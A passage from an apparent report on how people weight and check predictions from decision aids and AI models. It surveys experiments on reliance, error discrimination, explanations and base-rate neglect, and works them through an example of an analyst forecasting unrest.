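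The clearest measurements come from *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019). Sixty students inspected rectangles that stood for factory products, and longer rectangles were more likely to be defective. Half of the students had an easy version of the task (d′ = 2.3) and half had a hard one (d′ = 1). Each student did 100 trials with a poor aid and 100 with a good one, and learned after each trial whether the answer was right. The fifth column in the table below shows the aid for which the students' behaviour would have been correct, calculated by running the threshold formula backwards.

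| Student's d′ | Aid's d′ | Ideal gap between thresholds | Observed gap | Aid d′ that would justify the observed gap | Best possible aided d′ | Observed aided d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

In both groups the good aid's d′ was 1.3 higher than the poor one's, but the students behaved as if it were only about 0.5 higher. They had noticed that the good aid was better, rating its ability at 5.4 out of 7 and the poor one's at 3.9. The students with the hard task lost most. They reached a d′ of 2.0, but would have reached 2.3 if they had simply copied the good aid. Douer and Meyer concluded that these students overestimated their own ability compared with the aid's.

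The third row most closely resembles a skilled analyst using a weak model. These students gave the poor aid the right weight on average, yet their d′ was 2.1, below the 2.3 possible from the rectangles alone. Inconsistent weighting or ordinary errors in judging length could explain this. Douer and Meyer did not have the students work without an aid, so their results do not show whether the poor aid worsened the students' performance.

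*Leaving money on the table* confirmed the shortfall with good aids in a larger sample. Its 127 participants did a detection task with and without an aid, and task difficulty and aid reliability varied between participants. Aided performance always fell short of the ideal, most of all when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. *Leaving money on the table* attributes this to people failing to rely more on an aid when it is better or when they need it more. Evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on an aid when the task is harder. Botzer, Meyer and Parmet found that harder tasks did not change how strongly people responded to cues, whereas participants in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, who sorted shapes, were more influenced by the aid when the task was difficult.

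These experiments suggest that people adjust to an aid's validity in the right direction but not far enough, so they underweight good aids and may overweight very bad ones. Meyer and Kuchar connect this with a long-known tendency, called sluggish beta, to move a threshold too little in response to base rates and payoffs. That explains the underweighting but not the response to worthless warnings, for which the threshold should not move at all. A better explanation may be that people begin by assuming that any aid on the screen is moderately informative and revise that assumption too slowly. One exception comes from experiments that J. D. Ingleby published in 1974, in which listeners trying to detect a sound gave a visual cue too little weight unless it was highly valid. When it was, they seemed to attend less to the sound, although the sound was still more informative than the cue.

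We can roughly estimate where underweighting turns into overweighting by extending Douer and Meyer's results for students with a d′ of 1 in a straight line below the range tested. If the line holds, these students would give about the right weight to an aid with a d′ of 0.6 and too much to anything worse. They would treat a worthless aid as if its d′ were about 0.4, which would lower the accuracy of the analyst in the running example by a little under one percentage point. The line is based on only two observations, but the estimate agrees with Bartlett and McCarley's 2021 finding that people used a 60% reliable aid almost as well as possible. It also suggests that the large losses in the table of beliefs require more than ordinary sluggishness, such as a misleading claim about the model.

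### Whether disclosure and feedback correct the weight

The obvious remedy is to tell people how good the model is. Bartlett and McCarley did this plainly in three experiments with 113 participants in all. Participants judged, with help from an aid, whether an image made of random dots was mostly blue or mostly orange. The instructions said that tests had shown the aid to be correct 93% of the time, and participants learned after every trial whether they had answered correctly. In the third experiment, they also gained or lost five points on each trial.

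Participants were right about 84% of the time unaided and about 90% of the time with the aid, but they would have done better by copying it. The gap between their thresholds was only about half of the ideal gap in each experiment. Neither the points nor a number showing how strong the aid's evidence was on each trial made a visible difference.

The participants' accuracy was closest to what people would achieve by settling disagreements with the aid at random, following it with a probability equal to its reliability. This strategy does limited harm when the aid is excellent. But if the unrest analyst followed the weak model in 60% of their disagreements, she would be right only 63.6% of the time, well below her unaided accuracy. The participants' thresholds did not match this strategy, though, so they may have used a different one that produced similar accuracy.

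Disclosing a model's accuracy increases reliance on a good model more than it reduces reliance on a weak one. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their own. Everyone saw the same model predictions, but the researchers told some participants that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in earlier tests and told the others nothing. Those told 90% or 95% followed the model more often than the rest, while those told 60% or 70% behaved much like those told nothing.

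Halfway through, Yin and colleagues showed all participants their own accuracy and the model's, which was 80%. After that, the accuracy participants had been told at the start mattered much less, accounting for 1.4% of the variation in how often they switched to the model's answer, down from about 6%. In a second experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 757 people to a model that was right either 100% or 55% of the time in the first half. Once participants had seen the 55% result, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between those who had been told the model was 60% accurate and those who had been told 90%.

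In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, participants told that the model was 90% accurate still followed it more than those told 50%, even after learning that its latest predictions had been right 55% of the time. An inflated accuracy claim can therefore keep influencing people after they have seen evidence against it. The researchers also found signs that people compared the model's record with their own and trusted it more if it had done better. That comparison helps an analyst choose which of the two to follow, but not decide how much weight to give a less accurate model.

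Publishing a figure may also make a system seem more trustworthy, whatever the figure is. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people who knew the false alarm rate of an automated target recognition system trusted it more than people who did not, but they trusted it equally whether the rate was low or high. Equal trust was reasonable there because the researchers kept the system's overall ability the same. But a general rise in trust would be unwelcome with a weak model.

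The kind of accuracy figure people receive also matters. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues had 72 engineering students choose the threshold at which a fault detector would raise a warning. All of them knew how common faults were and what each kind of error cost. One third also received the detector's hit and false alarm rates, and another third received its predictive values, the probabilities of a fault after a warning and of no fault when there is no warning. No group chose the best thresholds, but the students with predictive values came closest, probably because these values spare people from having to apply Bayes' rule. The unrest analyst would likewise find it easier to use the statement that unrest follows 60% of the model's warnings than its hit and false alarm rates. However, the students had only the detector's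 evidence, so the experiment did not test how they would combine it with their own.

Feedback has also had mixed results. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Effects of trust, self-confidence, and feedback on the use of decision automation*, describe a common hypothesis that people rely on a system when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. If so, feedback should work by correcting whichever of the two is wrong. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, tested the part about self-confidence. Students judged whether prospective jurors favoured physician-assisted suicide, using five facts about each, and could consult an equation that was right 77% of the time. They seldom consulted it, performed worse than it did, and remained highly overconfident.

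Giving the students the correct answers did not reduce their overconfidence, and neither did ordinary feedback on how well their confidence matched their results. An enhanced form of that feedback did, and the students then relied more on the equation and made better judgements. Sieck and Arkes also describe an earlier study in which people picked baseball's most valuable players with the help of a rule that was right about 75% of the time. Those who knew less about baseball followed the rule more and did better than those who knew more. Both results concern aids that people trusted too little. With a weak model, lowering the analyst's confidence in her own reports could lead her to give the model more weight than the break-even point.

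People sometimes give a model roughly the right weight without any stated figure. In *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022), more than 400 people played a game of drilling for oil on a map, with 25 attempts on each of three maps. A system suggested where to drill, and the researchers made it less accurate for some players by adding random errors to its suggestions. Players tended to score better with the system than without it, even though it was less accurate than people playing alone, and they stayed closer to its suggestions when it was more accurate. Their answers to a later survey reflected its accuracy less well than their behaviour did.

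The game had unusually good conditions for learning. Players saw the yield of a site as soon as they drilled it, and neighbouring sites had similar yields, so they learned something about the next suggestion from each result. The measure of reliance also makes the players look somewhat better at relying on good systems than they were. Solans and colleagues measured the distance between the suggested site and the chosen one, and a player who ignored a good system but found the oil herself would also have drilled close to its suggestions.

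An analyst who forecasts once a month learns far more slowly than Douer and Meyer's students, who had 100 trials with each aid. She would need more than eight years to make that many forecasts. If the weak model's true accuracy is 60%, its record over 50 months will usually fall between 46% and 74%, so it could look worthless or as good as she is. The 1,000 predictions from many provinces would narrow that range to between 57% and 63%, provided the model does about as well in her province as in the others.

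## Whether analysts can recognise a wrong prediction

Each month the analyst accepts or rejects the model's prediction, however much weight she gives it. Comparing the prediction with her field reports helps only if she then rejects wrong predictions more often than correct ones. Her ability to do this is called error discrimination. Without it, she does no better than if she chose at random whether to believe the model. An analyst with a great deal of it can benefit even from a model less accurate than she is.

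In *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) used elementary probability to calculate the value of being able to recognise a wrong prediction. They were considering the expert systems of the 1980s, which recommended a solution that the user could reject. A user who rejected the advice had to solve the problem herself in the remaining time.

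### What error discrimination is worth

In their first example, an aid gives correct advice 70% of the time, and the user is right 60% of the time on her own. She knows that the aid makes mistakes, so she thinks about each recommendation and accepts half of them, but she is no more likely to accept correct advice than wrong advice. After a rejection she has less time, and she is right only 40% of the time. Her accuracy is then

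0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55%

She would have been right 60% of the time if she had ignored the aid, and 70% if she had copied it. If she accepts advice at random, her accuracy rises linearly with the share she accepts, from 40% if she rejects everything to 70% if she accepts everything. She has to accept two thirds of the advice to match the 60% she would have achieved by ignoring the aid. Lehner and colleagues concluded that a user without error discrimination should either always follow an aid or always ignore it.

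They then treated correct and wrong advice separately:

aided accuracy = a × t + r × [a × (1 − t) + (1 − a) × (1 − f)]

Here a is the aid's accuracy, t is the share of correct advice the user accepts, f is the share of wrong advice she accepts, and r is her accuracy after a rejection. The first three rows of the table are their examples, and the other three use the same equation with different assumptions.

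| Aid's accuracy | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Accuracy after a rejection | Aided accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 40% | 66% |
| 55% | 90% | 10% | 40% | 68% |
| 55% | 70% | 30% | 40% | 58% |
| 70% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 70% | 70% | 30% | 60% | 74% |

In the third row, an aid that is right less often than the user still raises her accuracy from 60% to 68%. This assumes that she accepts 90% of correct advice and only 10% of wrong advice, which requires a d′ of about 2.6. Lehner and colleagues chose those figures only for illustration. In the fourth row, where she is less able to tell correct advice from wrong, she is slightly less accurate with the same aid than when working alone.

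The fifth row repeats the first example without the lost time. Her accuracy is 65%, so the harm in that example came entirely from the assumption that rejecting an answer cuts her accuracy from 60% to 40%. Lehner and colleagues considered the objection that studying an aid's reasoning might help a user solve the problem, even if she rejects its answer. They replied that a program could show her the useful analysis without recommending anything.

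A user can also gain by recognising which problems she can't solve. Suppose she judges correctly 70% of the time whether she can solve a problem, and copies the aid whenever she expects to fail. If this judgement takes no time, she gets 42% of cases right on her own and another 32% by copying the aid, or 74% in all. This matches the last row of the table, so under these assumptions knowing when she will fail helps her as much as knowing when the aid will.

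Lehner and colleagues doubted that most users have any error discrimination, the ability to tell a model's wrong predictions from its right ones, before they have worked on the problem themselves. They argued that this would require the less accurate party to judge better than the more accurate one. Their argument does not account for the possibility that the user and the model have different evidence. The unrest analyst may be less accurate than a good model in most months but have heard this month that the army has cancelled all leave.

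Lehner and colleagues' treatment of shared errors needs correcting. They imagined an aid that solves 70% of problems, including all of the 60% that the user can solve. The user accepts 70% of the aid's correct advice and 30% of its wrong advice. After rejecting correct advice, she finds the right answer 86% of the time (0.6 / 0.7), but after rejecting wrong advice she never does. Her overall accuracy is 67%. Lehner and colleagues compared this with 68% for unrelated errors and decided that the effect was small enough to ignore.

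However, their own equation gives 66% for the case they used as a comparison, which is the second row of the table. In that row, rejecting a prediction also takes up some of the user's time, whereas the 67% is for a user who keeps her full ability, so it should be compared with the 74% in the last row. Shared errors therefore lower her accuracy by seven percentage points, and she would be right more often, 70% of the time, if she copied the aid.

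### Why wrong forecasts are hard to spot

The unrest model gives only a yes or a no, so an analyst who rejects a prediction of unrest is predicting calm. She has no second problem to solve and loses no time. But deciding whether the prediction is correct is now the same task as deciding whether unrest is coming, and the equation becomes

aided accuracy = a × t + (1 − a) × (1 − f)

When the analyst in the running example gives the weak model the right weight, she accepts 81.6% of its correct predictions and 46.0% of its wrong ones. Her d′ for error discrimination is therefore z(0.816) − z(0.460) = 1.0, the same as her own d′ for unrest. If she gives the model more weight, she accepts more of both its correct and its wrong predictions, but this d′ stays at 1.0.

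As long as her errors and the model's are unrelated, she can therefore recognise its wrong predictions only as well as she can forecast unrest from her field reports. Experience with the model helps only if it teaches her something about when the model fails. To do better, she needs either stronger evidence about the province or evidence about how the model reached this month's prediction. She might learn, for example, that one of the newspapers it relies on has stopped publishing.

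### How thoroughly people check

Both calculations assume that the analyst makes the check. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments, with 256 participants, on whether people do. Participants in a simulated chemical plant did sums to order chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers. The system showed a red light if it suspected a fault and a green light otherwise. Its d′ was about 1.1 throughout, but the researchers varied how common faults were, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the alarms were correct, depending on the group.

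In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm, and nothing on the screen distinguished true alarms from false ones. Of the 35 people whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored nearly all of them and three acted on nearly all of them. The other 16 acted on some and ignored others, so they were accepting advice at random, like the user in Lehner and colleagues' first example.

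In the second experiment, 80 new participants could open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not do their sums. Participants checked almost every alarm, even when 90% of them were false. Manzey and colleagues had expected people to check most when half of the alarms were correct, because an alarm then leaves the most doubt.

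As a result, participants with the least trustworthy alarms made the best decisions. Participants responded correctly to 98% of alarms when only 10% of the alarms were true, but to 82% when 70% were true and 87% when 90% were true. People with the more trustworthy alarms often acted without checking and so accepted the false ones. However, checking reduced the number of orders participants completed. Participants in the three groups with the less trustworthy alarms completed about 61 orders, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

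Participants also treated the two kinds of error differently, although both lost them the same number of points. Many people accepted a 10% risk of acting on a false alarm when 90% of alarms were true, but hardly anyone accepted a 10% risk of ignoring a true alarm when 90% were false. An analyst with the same preference would check predictions of calm more carefully than equally reliable predictions of unrest, because wrongly accepting a prediction of calm means missing real unrest.

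These results show how a weak alarm affects decisions when people can learn the truth in eight seconds by opening an image. The unrest analyst has no such image. If she checks every prediction against field reports and tells correct predictions from wrong ones with a d′ of 1, she will still accept many wrong predictions and reject many correct ones.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua offers a simple model of why better advice might lead to worse decisions. A correct decision is worth 1 to the user, and checking the advice takes effort worth C but always reveals the right answer. She therefore checks only when the chance that the advice is wrong exceeds C. If C is 0.2, she checks a recommendation that has a 25% chance of being wrong and always gets the right answer, but she accepts one that has a 10% chance of being wrong without checking, and so is wrong one time in ten.

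The user in this model is still better off with the better advice. She gets an average of 0.9 by accepting it, compared with 0.8 if she checks, after subtracting the effort of checking. Her employer, who cares about accuracy and doesn't bear that effort, may judge the outcome differently. The result is also weaker if checks are imperfect. Dell'Acqua assumed perfect checks to keep the mathematics simple and expected the tension between advice and effort to remain without that assumption.

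He tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 job applications. The applications described real people who had taken an international test of adult skills, and the recruiters decided whether each person's mathematical ability was above a threshold. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter either no AI or one that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. He told them roughly how accurate their AI was and gave them feedback on the first 12 applications. The table covers the other 32, with the results for the AI groups adjusted for differences between recruiters.

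| AI | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application | Recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 20 | – |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 30 | 53% |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 19 | 74% |
| Always right | 84.8% | 19 | 85% |

Dell'Acqua describes the recruiters with the 85% accurate AI as having fallen asleep at the wheel. But they spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, which suggests a slightly different account. The recruiters with the weaker AI changed their behaviour by taking 50% longer, perhaps because its advice raised questions that it didn't answer.

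There is little evidence that this extra effort improved decisions. The two groups differed by one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). On a ten-point scale that also counted the recruiters' confidence, the weaker AI's advantage was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. The weaker AI mainly helped recruiters with a lot of hiring experience, who were 3.1 points more accurate than similar recruiters without AI. For less experienced recruiters, the difference was 0.4 points.

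Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, interpreted the same figures differently. Recruiters with the better AI could have been right 85% of the time by copying it, so using their own judgement lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. Those with the weaker AI did no better than the AI alone. Collins also noticed that the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" and making "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as performing "well" and making "some", so this wording, rather than the stated accuracy, could have caused the difference in effort.

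Recruiters reportedly agreed with the weaker AI 53% of the time. If they had ignored it completely, and their errors had been unrelated to its errors, they would still have agreed with it about 61% of the time. For both the 53% agreement and their accuracy of 75.4% to hold, they must have rejected roughly 95% of its wrong recommendations and about 31% of its correct ones. By the same calculation, recruiters with the better AI rejected only about half of its wrong recommendations. Catching 95% of errors would be extraordinary for people who are right 72% of the time on their own. Someone should repeat the experiment before an employer chooses a weaker model to keep its staff alert.

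### How the prediction can bias the check

Even a careful check can fail if the analyst looks only for evidence that supports the prediction. In *Improving Analysis*, Rodgers (2006), who had worked as both a psychologist and an Air Force intelligence officer, compared intelligence analysts with clinical psychologists. He summarised research showing that people tend to look for evidence that supports their beliefs and rarely look for evidence that could correct them. He argued that this can also make people overconfident. Most of his evidence comes from clinicians and laboratory experiments, so applying it to analysts who check a model is an inference.

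Suppose the analyst has five independent contacts in the province, each of whom reports trouble in 60% of the months that precede unrest and in 40% of quiet months. After the model predicts unrest, she calls them one by one until one reports trouble, and then treats the prediction as confirmed. She will find such a report in 99% of the months that precede unrest, but also in 92% of quiet months. Her confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 1.07, so it is almost no evidence that the prediction is right.

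If she calls all five and goes with the majority, most of them report trouble in 68% of the months that precede unrest and in 32% of quiet months, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.2. The contacts and their reports are the same in both cases, but now she also counts the reports of calm. She would avoid the first mistake if, before seeing the prediction, she set a rule for when to stop calling.

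Rodgers also warned about evidence that seems consistent only because it is redundant or comes from a small or biased sample. If three of the five contacts get their news from the same local radio station, their three reports of trouble may be one report repeated. The analyst could then believe she had checked the prediction thoroughly after hearing the same rumour three times. If the model also processes that station's reports, its prediction is based on the same rumour.

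Anchoring is the tendency to keep a judgement close to the first answer one has seen. An analyst who has just read a prediction of unrest may interpret an ambiguous report of crowded streets as a sign of tension, when she would have thought of a market day had she read the report first. She then counts the prediction twice, once when it affects how she reads the reports and again when she combines it with them. In the running example, suppose that anchoring moves her score 0.4 towards the prediction and that she then moves her threshold by the correct 0.4. Her accuracy is 69.4%, the same as if she had given the weak model twice the right weight, and almost all of the model's benefit is lost.

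She would find this hard to notice, because her notes would show that the field reports supported the prediction. Her superiors might even take the close agreement between the two as evidence that the model is good.

Time pressure affects whether people check. In their third experiment, Manzey and colleagues made each check take about 14 seconds instead of eight, and participants checked only slightly less often. In the fourth, they kept the short check but gave participants another task to do at the same time, which had more effect. When only 10% of alarms were true, participants ignored most of them, and when 70% were true, they acted on most of them without checking. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response.

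The extra task also made people less careful about green lights. When about 7% of green lights were wrong, participants in the second experiment checked around 40% of them, but those with the extra task checked about 9%. Even when more than a quarter of green lights were wrong, participants with the extra task checked only about 30%. Overwork could therefore make an analyst less careful about checking predictions of calm, which give her no obvious reason to call anyone.

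### Whether training and explanations help

Lehner and colleagues suggested that developers could teach users how the aid works, program it to flag cases in which it is likely to fail, or teach users about common errors of human judgement. They cited an earlier experiment by Lehner and Zirk in which even a rudimentary understanding of an expert system led to dramatic improvements. However, a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that both experts and novices make errors by relying on imperfect aids, and that neither training nor instructions prevent this.

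The type of training may affect which errors people catch. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid miss faults, while the others only heard that it might fail. Those who had seen it miss faults monitored the process more carefully and overlooked fewer faults. But they did not check its diagnoses any better, and followed wrong ones as often as the others did.

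The experiment had only 24 participants, so it may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Still, it suggests that people learn to guard against the kind of error they have seen. An analyst who remembers a coup that the model failed to predict might examine predictions of calm more closely but still accept false alarms. Training should therefore include examples of both kinds of error.

Explanations seem more promising because they can give the analyst information about the prediction that her field reports cannot. If she sees that a forecast of unrest relies on a news story she knows to be false, she can reject the forecast without deciding how likely unrest is. However, experiments suggest that explanations help people accept correct advice more reliably than they help them reject wrong advice.

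In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) asked 193 people to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An automated aid recommended one of them and gave accurate information on either 65% or 90% of missions. An explanation could reveal its errors, such as leaving a thunderstorm out of its calculations. All participants saw the aid's scores for the two vehicles, and half also saw how it had calculated them.

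When the recommendation was correct, participants who saw the aid's calculations accepted it and correctly judged the aid's information 94% of the time, compared with 88% for those who did not. The benefit was largest with the less reliable aid. When the recommendation was wrong, seeing the calculations made no detectable difference. Participants who saw them rejected 76% of the less reliable aid's wrong recommendations and 65% of the more reliable aid's. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people examined the calculations less closely when they expected the aid to be right, but they did not measure where people looked.

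Explaining an aid once, before people use it, may do more than adding information to every recommendation. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), students steered a ship to avoid collisions, using an aid whose advice on turning was right 87.5% of the time. In the first experiment, the instructions explained that the aid's advice was based on safety, efficiency and the rules of navigation. Participants followed the advice more often, and steered more safely, than people in an earlier experiment had. However, the researchers had also changed the aid to take account of the rules, so the explanation may not account for all of the improvement.

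In the second experiment, showing half of the participants how confident the aid was in each recommendation did not improve their performance. Participants followed the advice less often on harder problems, where the aid was also less reliable. This is a crude way of telling wrong advice from right, and it can backfire because people often get the same problems wrong as the aid does.

People may also find an explanation too demanding to use while collecting their own evidence. In Patton, Wickens and colleagues' *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), participants moved their own ship around a screen to discover which of six other ships was following or hunting it. An aid highlighted the most likely suspect, and half the participants also read an explanation of why it was highlighted. The aid made people faster and more accurate, though they still performed below the best possible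 level. The explanation had little effect on anything the researchers measured.

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. Concept bottleneck models first detect features that a person can understand, such as a striped chest on a bird, and then base their prediction only on those features, so a user can check each one separately. The paper reports two studies with 705 people in total. Each person classified ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. Some participants had no help, some saw only the model's prediction, and some also saw the six features it had looked for. A fourth group could correct the features and see how the prediction changed.

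In the first study, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent. Those who saw only the model's prediction correctly judged 55% of the emails that the model got wrong. Those who also saw the features correctly judged 68% of them, a difference that just reached statistical significance. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 81% and 83%, because the model got only two emails in ten wrong. Catching the same share of errors would raise overall accuracy more with a weaker model.

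The second study, in which participants told two species of sparrow apart, had a different result. The table shows their accuracy on birds the model classified correctly and on birds it misclassified. The figures marked "about" were calculated from the published averages.

| Support | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | about 69% |
| Prediction only | 85% | about 55% |
| Prediction and features | 90% | about 50% |
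| Features that users could correct | 89% | 60% |

Seeing the features made people more likely to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. Only the improvements over unaided participants on birds the model identified correctly were statistically significant, so the decline in the right-hand column may be partly chance. But the pattern is what one would expect if people trusted the prediction because it came with a list of features, without checking the list against the picture.

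Participants who could correct the features did so mostly where the model had made a mistake, but they missed most of the mistakes. They changed 33% of the wrongly detected features in the bird study and 22% in the email study. About a third of these participants never changed a feature. In the bird study, participants were right on 88% of the items where they changed a feature and 79% of the items where they didn't. This difference might reflect their motivation or the items they chose to work on.

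Bogani and colleagues concluded that such models help most when the task is difficult, the features are easy to identify and people use the controls. This conclusion fits the overall results better than it fits the results for wrong predictions. Participants' ability to catch errors improved most clearly with the emails, a familiar subject with rather vague features, such as time pressure. Perhaps participants knew enough about emails, but not about sparrows, to notice when the model's reasons were poor. If so, an experienced analyst would benefit more than a trainee from seeing why the model predicted unrest.

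The simplest protection against anchoring is for the analyst to judge the field reports before she sees the prediction. None of the experiments in this section compared this order with the reverse, so the case for it rests on the calculations. She should record her judgement as a probability, because the weak model could add nothing to a firm yes or no.

Having committed herself, she might be reluctant to change her mind. That would do little harm to her forecasts with the weak model, but a lot with a model much better than she is. In either case, the probabilities she writes down record her unaided judgement. Her superiors can compare them with her final forecasts to see whether she changes her mind more often when the model is right.

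## Rare events and the choice of which predictions to check

An analyst with one prediction a month can check it thoroughly, but many analysts have too many cases for that. Suppose the unrest analyst now covers every district in a large region. She has 10,000 cases a year, each covering one district for one month, and serious unrest follows in only 200. She checks a case by calling contacts in the district. She can't do this for every case, so she has to choose which predictions to check.

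### Why most alerts are false

Her model has a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 30%, so it is about as good as the equal model in the running example. It flags 140 of the 200 cases that precede unrest and 2,940 of the 9,800 that don't, so 4.5% of its 3,080 flags are correct. If unrest followed in half of all cases, 70% of the same model's flags would be correct. A flag multiplies the odds of unrest by 2.3 in both situations, but the odds before the flag are 1 to 49 in her data and even in the other case.

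*Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) gave clinical psychologists a simple standard for such cases. A test is efficient only if using it leads to more correct decisions than predicting from the base rate alone. The unrest model fails this standard, since copying it produces 3,000 errors while always predicting calm produces 200. Meehl and Rosen complained that research on tests almost never reported base rates, so readers could not tell which tests met the standard.

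An ideal analyst would also predict calm almost every time if misses and false alarms were equally bad. With a d′ of 1, she would predict unrest after a flag from the weak model only if her field reports scored about 3.5 standard deviations above the midpoint between her two curves. Very common events cause the same difficulty. According to *Predictive validities* (2009), a critique of admission tests, when at least 60% of applicants are suitable, a test with a correlation of 0.15 leads to more wrong decisions than admitting people at random.

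When attacks are rare, even a much more accurate detector may raise far more false alarms than true ones. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* estimates that a test with a 10% false alarm rate would raise 1.39 million false alarms a year. Reducing that rate to 0.01% would still leave 1,390. The test would produce fewer than four true positives a year, even on the pessimistic assumption of about one attack a year.

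*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that hit and false alarm rates are the wrong figures to give a clinician, who knows the test result and wants the probability of illness. However, a probability measured at one base rate does not apply at another, as the drop from 70% to 4.5% shows. A buyer therefore needs the model's hit and false alarm rates and the base rate in her own region.

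Experts may not adjust for the base rate themselves. Branch, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, asked 28 radiologists to estimate the probability of breast cancer from a detection system's yes or no output. The radiologists saw no X-rays, but they knew the system's hit and false alarm rates and whether 0.5% or 5% of the patients had cancer. Their estimates were 30 percentage points too high on average, and the base rate had no significant effect on them, although it should have had a large one. For example, if a system has a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a positive result means a 9% chance of cancer at the lower base rate and a 50% chance at the higher.

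A model can make people's neglect of base rates worse if its training data contain too many rare events. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with help from one model trained on balanced data and another trained on data with too many dengue cases. The skewed model made it harder for people to judge when to rely on the advice, and its bias and their neglect of base rates reinforced each other.

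### Three rules for checking

Suppose the analyst confirms 80% of real events and wrongly confirms 10% of non-events, and that her errors are unrelated to the model's. If she checks only the flagged cases, she confirms 112 of the 140 correct flags and 294 of the 2,940 false ones. Of her 406 confirmed warnings, 28% are correct, six times the share among the model's flags but still a minority.

She could also ignore the model and check every case, or check the flagged cases and a random 10% of the rest. The table compares these rules and repeats the last two with the weak model, which has a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40%.

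| Rule | Cases checked | Events found | Events missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case, no model | 10,000 | 160 | 40 | 980 |
| Flagged by the better model | 3,080 | 112 | 88 | 294 |
| The same, plus 10% of unflagged cases | 3,772 | 117 | 83 | 363 |
| Flagged by the weak model | 4,040 | 96 | 104 | 392 |
| The same, plus 10% of unflagged cases | 4,636 | 102 | 98 | 451 |

Using the better model as a filter cuts the work by more than two thirds and removes 686 false alarms, but it misses 48 events that the calls would have found. With the weak model, the analyst makes 960 more checks than with the better one, finds 16 fewer events and raises 98 more false alarms.

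When she checks only flagged cases, her overall rates are the products of the model's rates and the check's:

overall hit rate = model's hit rate × check's hit rate

overall false alarm rate = model's false alarm rate × check's false alarm rate

For the better model, the overall hit rate is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% and the overall false-alarm rate is 0.3 × 0.1 = 3%. The overall hit rate can never exceed the model's, because checking only flagged cases cannot recover misses. Even a perfect check, which would eliminate all 2,940 false alarms, would still miss the 60 events that the model did not flag.

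The filter also removes false alarms less efficiently than the table suggests. If the analyst called about every district but required stronger evidence before confirming a case, she could have the same 294 false alarms and find about 119 events, seven more than with the better model. If she accepted 392 false alarms, as with the weak model, she could find 129 events instead of 96. Both figures assume bell curves. The main reason to filter is therefore to save work.

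That can be a very good reason. Suppose she has time for only 1,000 checks a year. The table shows how many events she would find with each way of choosing cases.

| How she chooses 1,000 cases | Better model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all cases | 16 | 16 |
| At random from the flagged cases | 36 | 24 |
| The highest scores first | 63 | 34 |

Even the weak model doubles what she finds if it gives a graded score and she starts with the highest scores. A model that is useless by Meehl and Rosen's standard can still help her decide whom to call.

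These results would change if the model and her contacts tended to make the same errors. If the rumours that mislead her contacts also misled the model, it might flag all 980 of the quiet cases that her calls would wrongly confirm, and filtering would remove none of her false alarms. But if the events that the model flags are also the easiest for her contacts to recognise, she would find up to 140 of them instead of 112.

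### What a sample of unflagged cases is for

A random check of unflagged cases finds few events. In the example, 100 checks find 3.6 events among the better model's flags but only 0.7 among the cases it didn't flag. The purpose of the random check is to learn how many events the model misses. An analyst who checks only flags may never learn this, especially if she is looking for something hidden, such as a weapons programme. The risk is lower for unrest, which usually becomes visible eventually.

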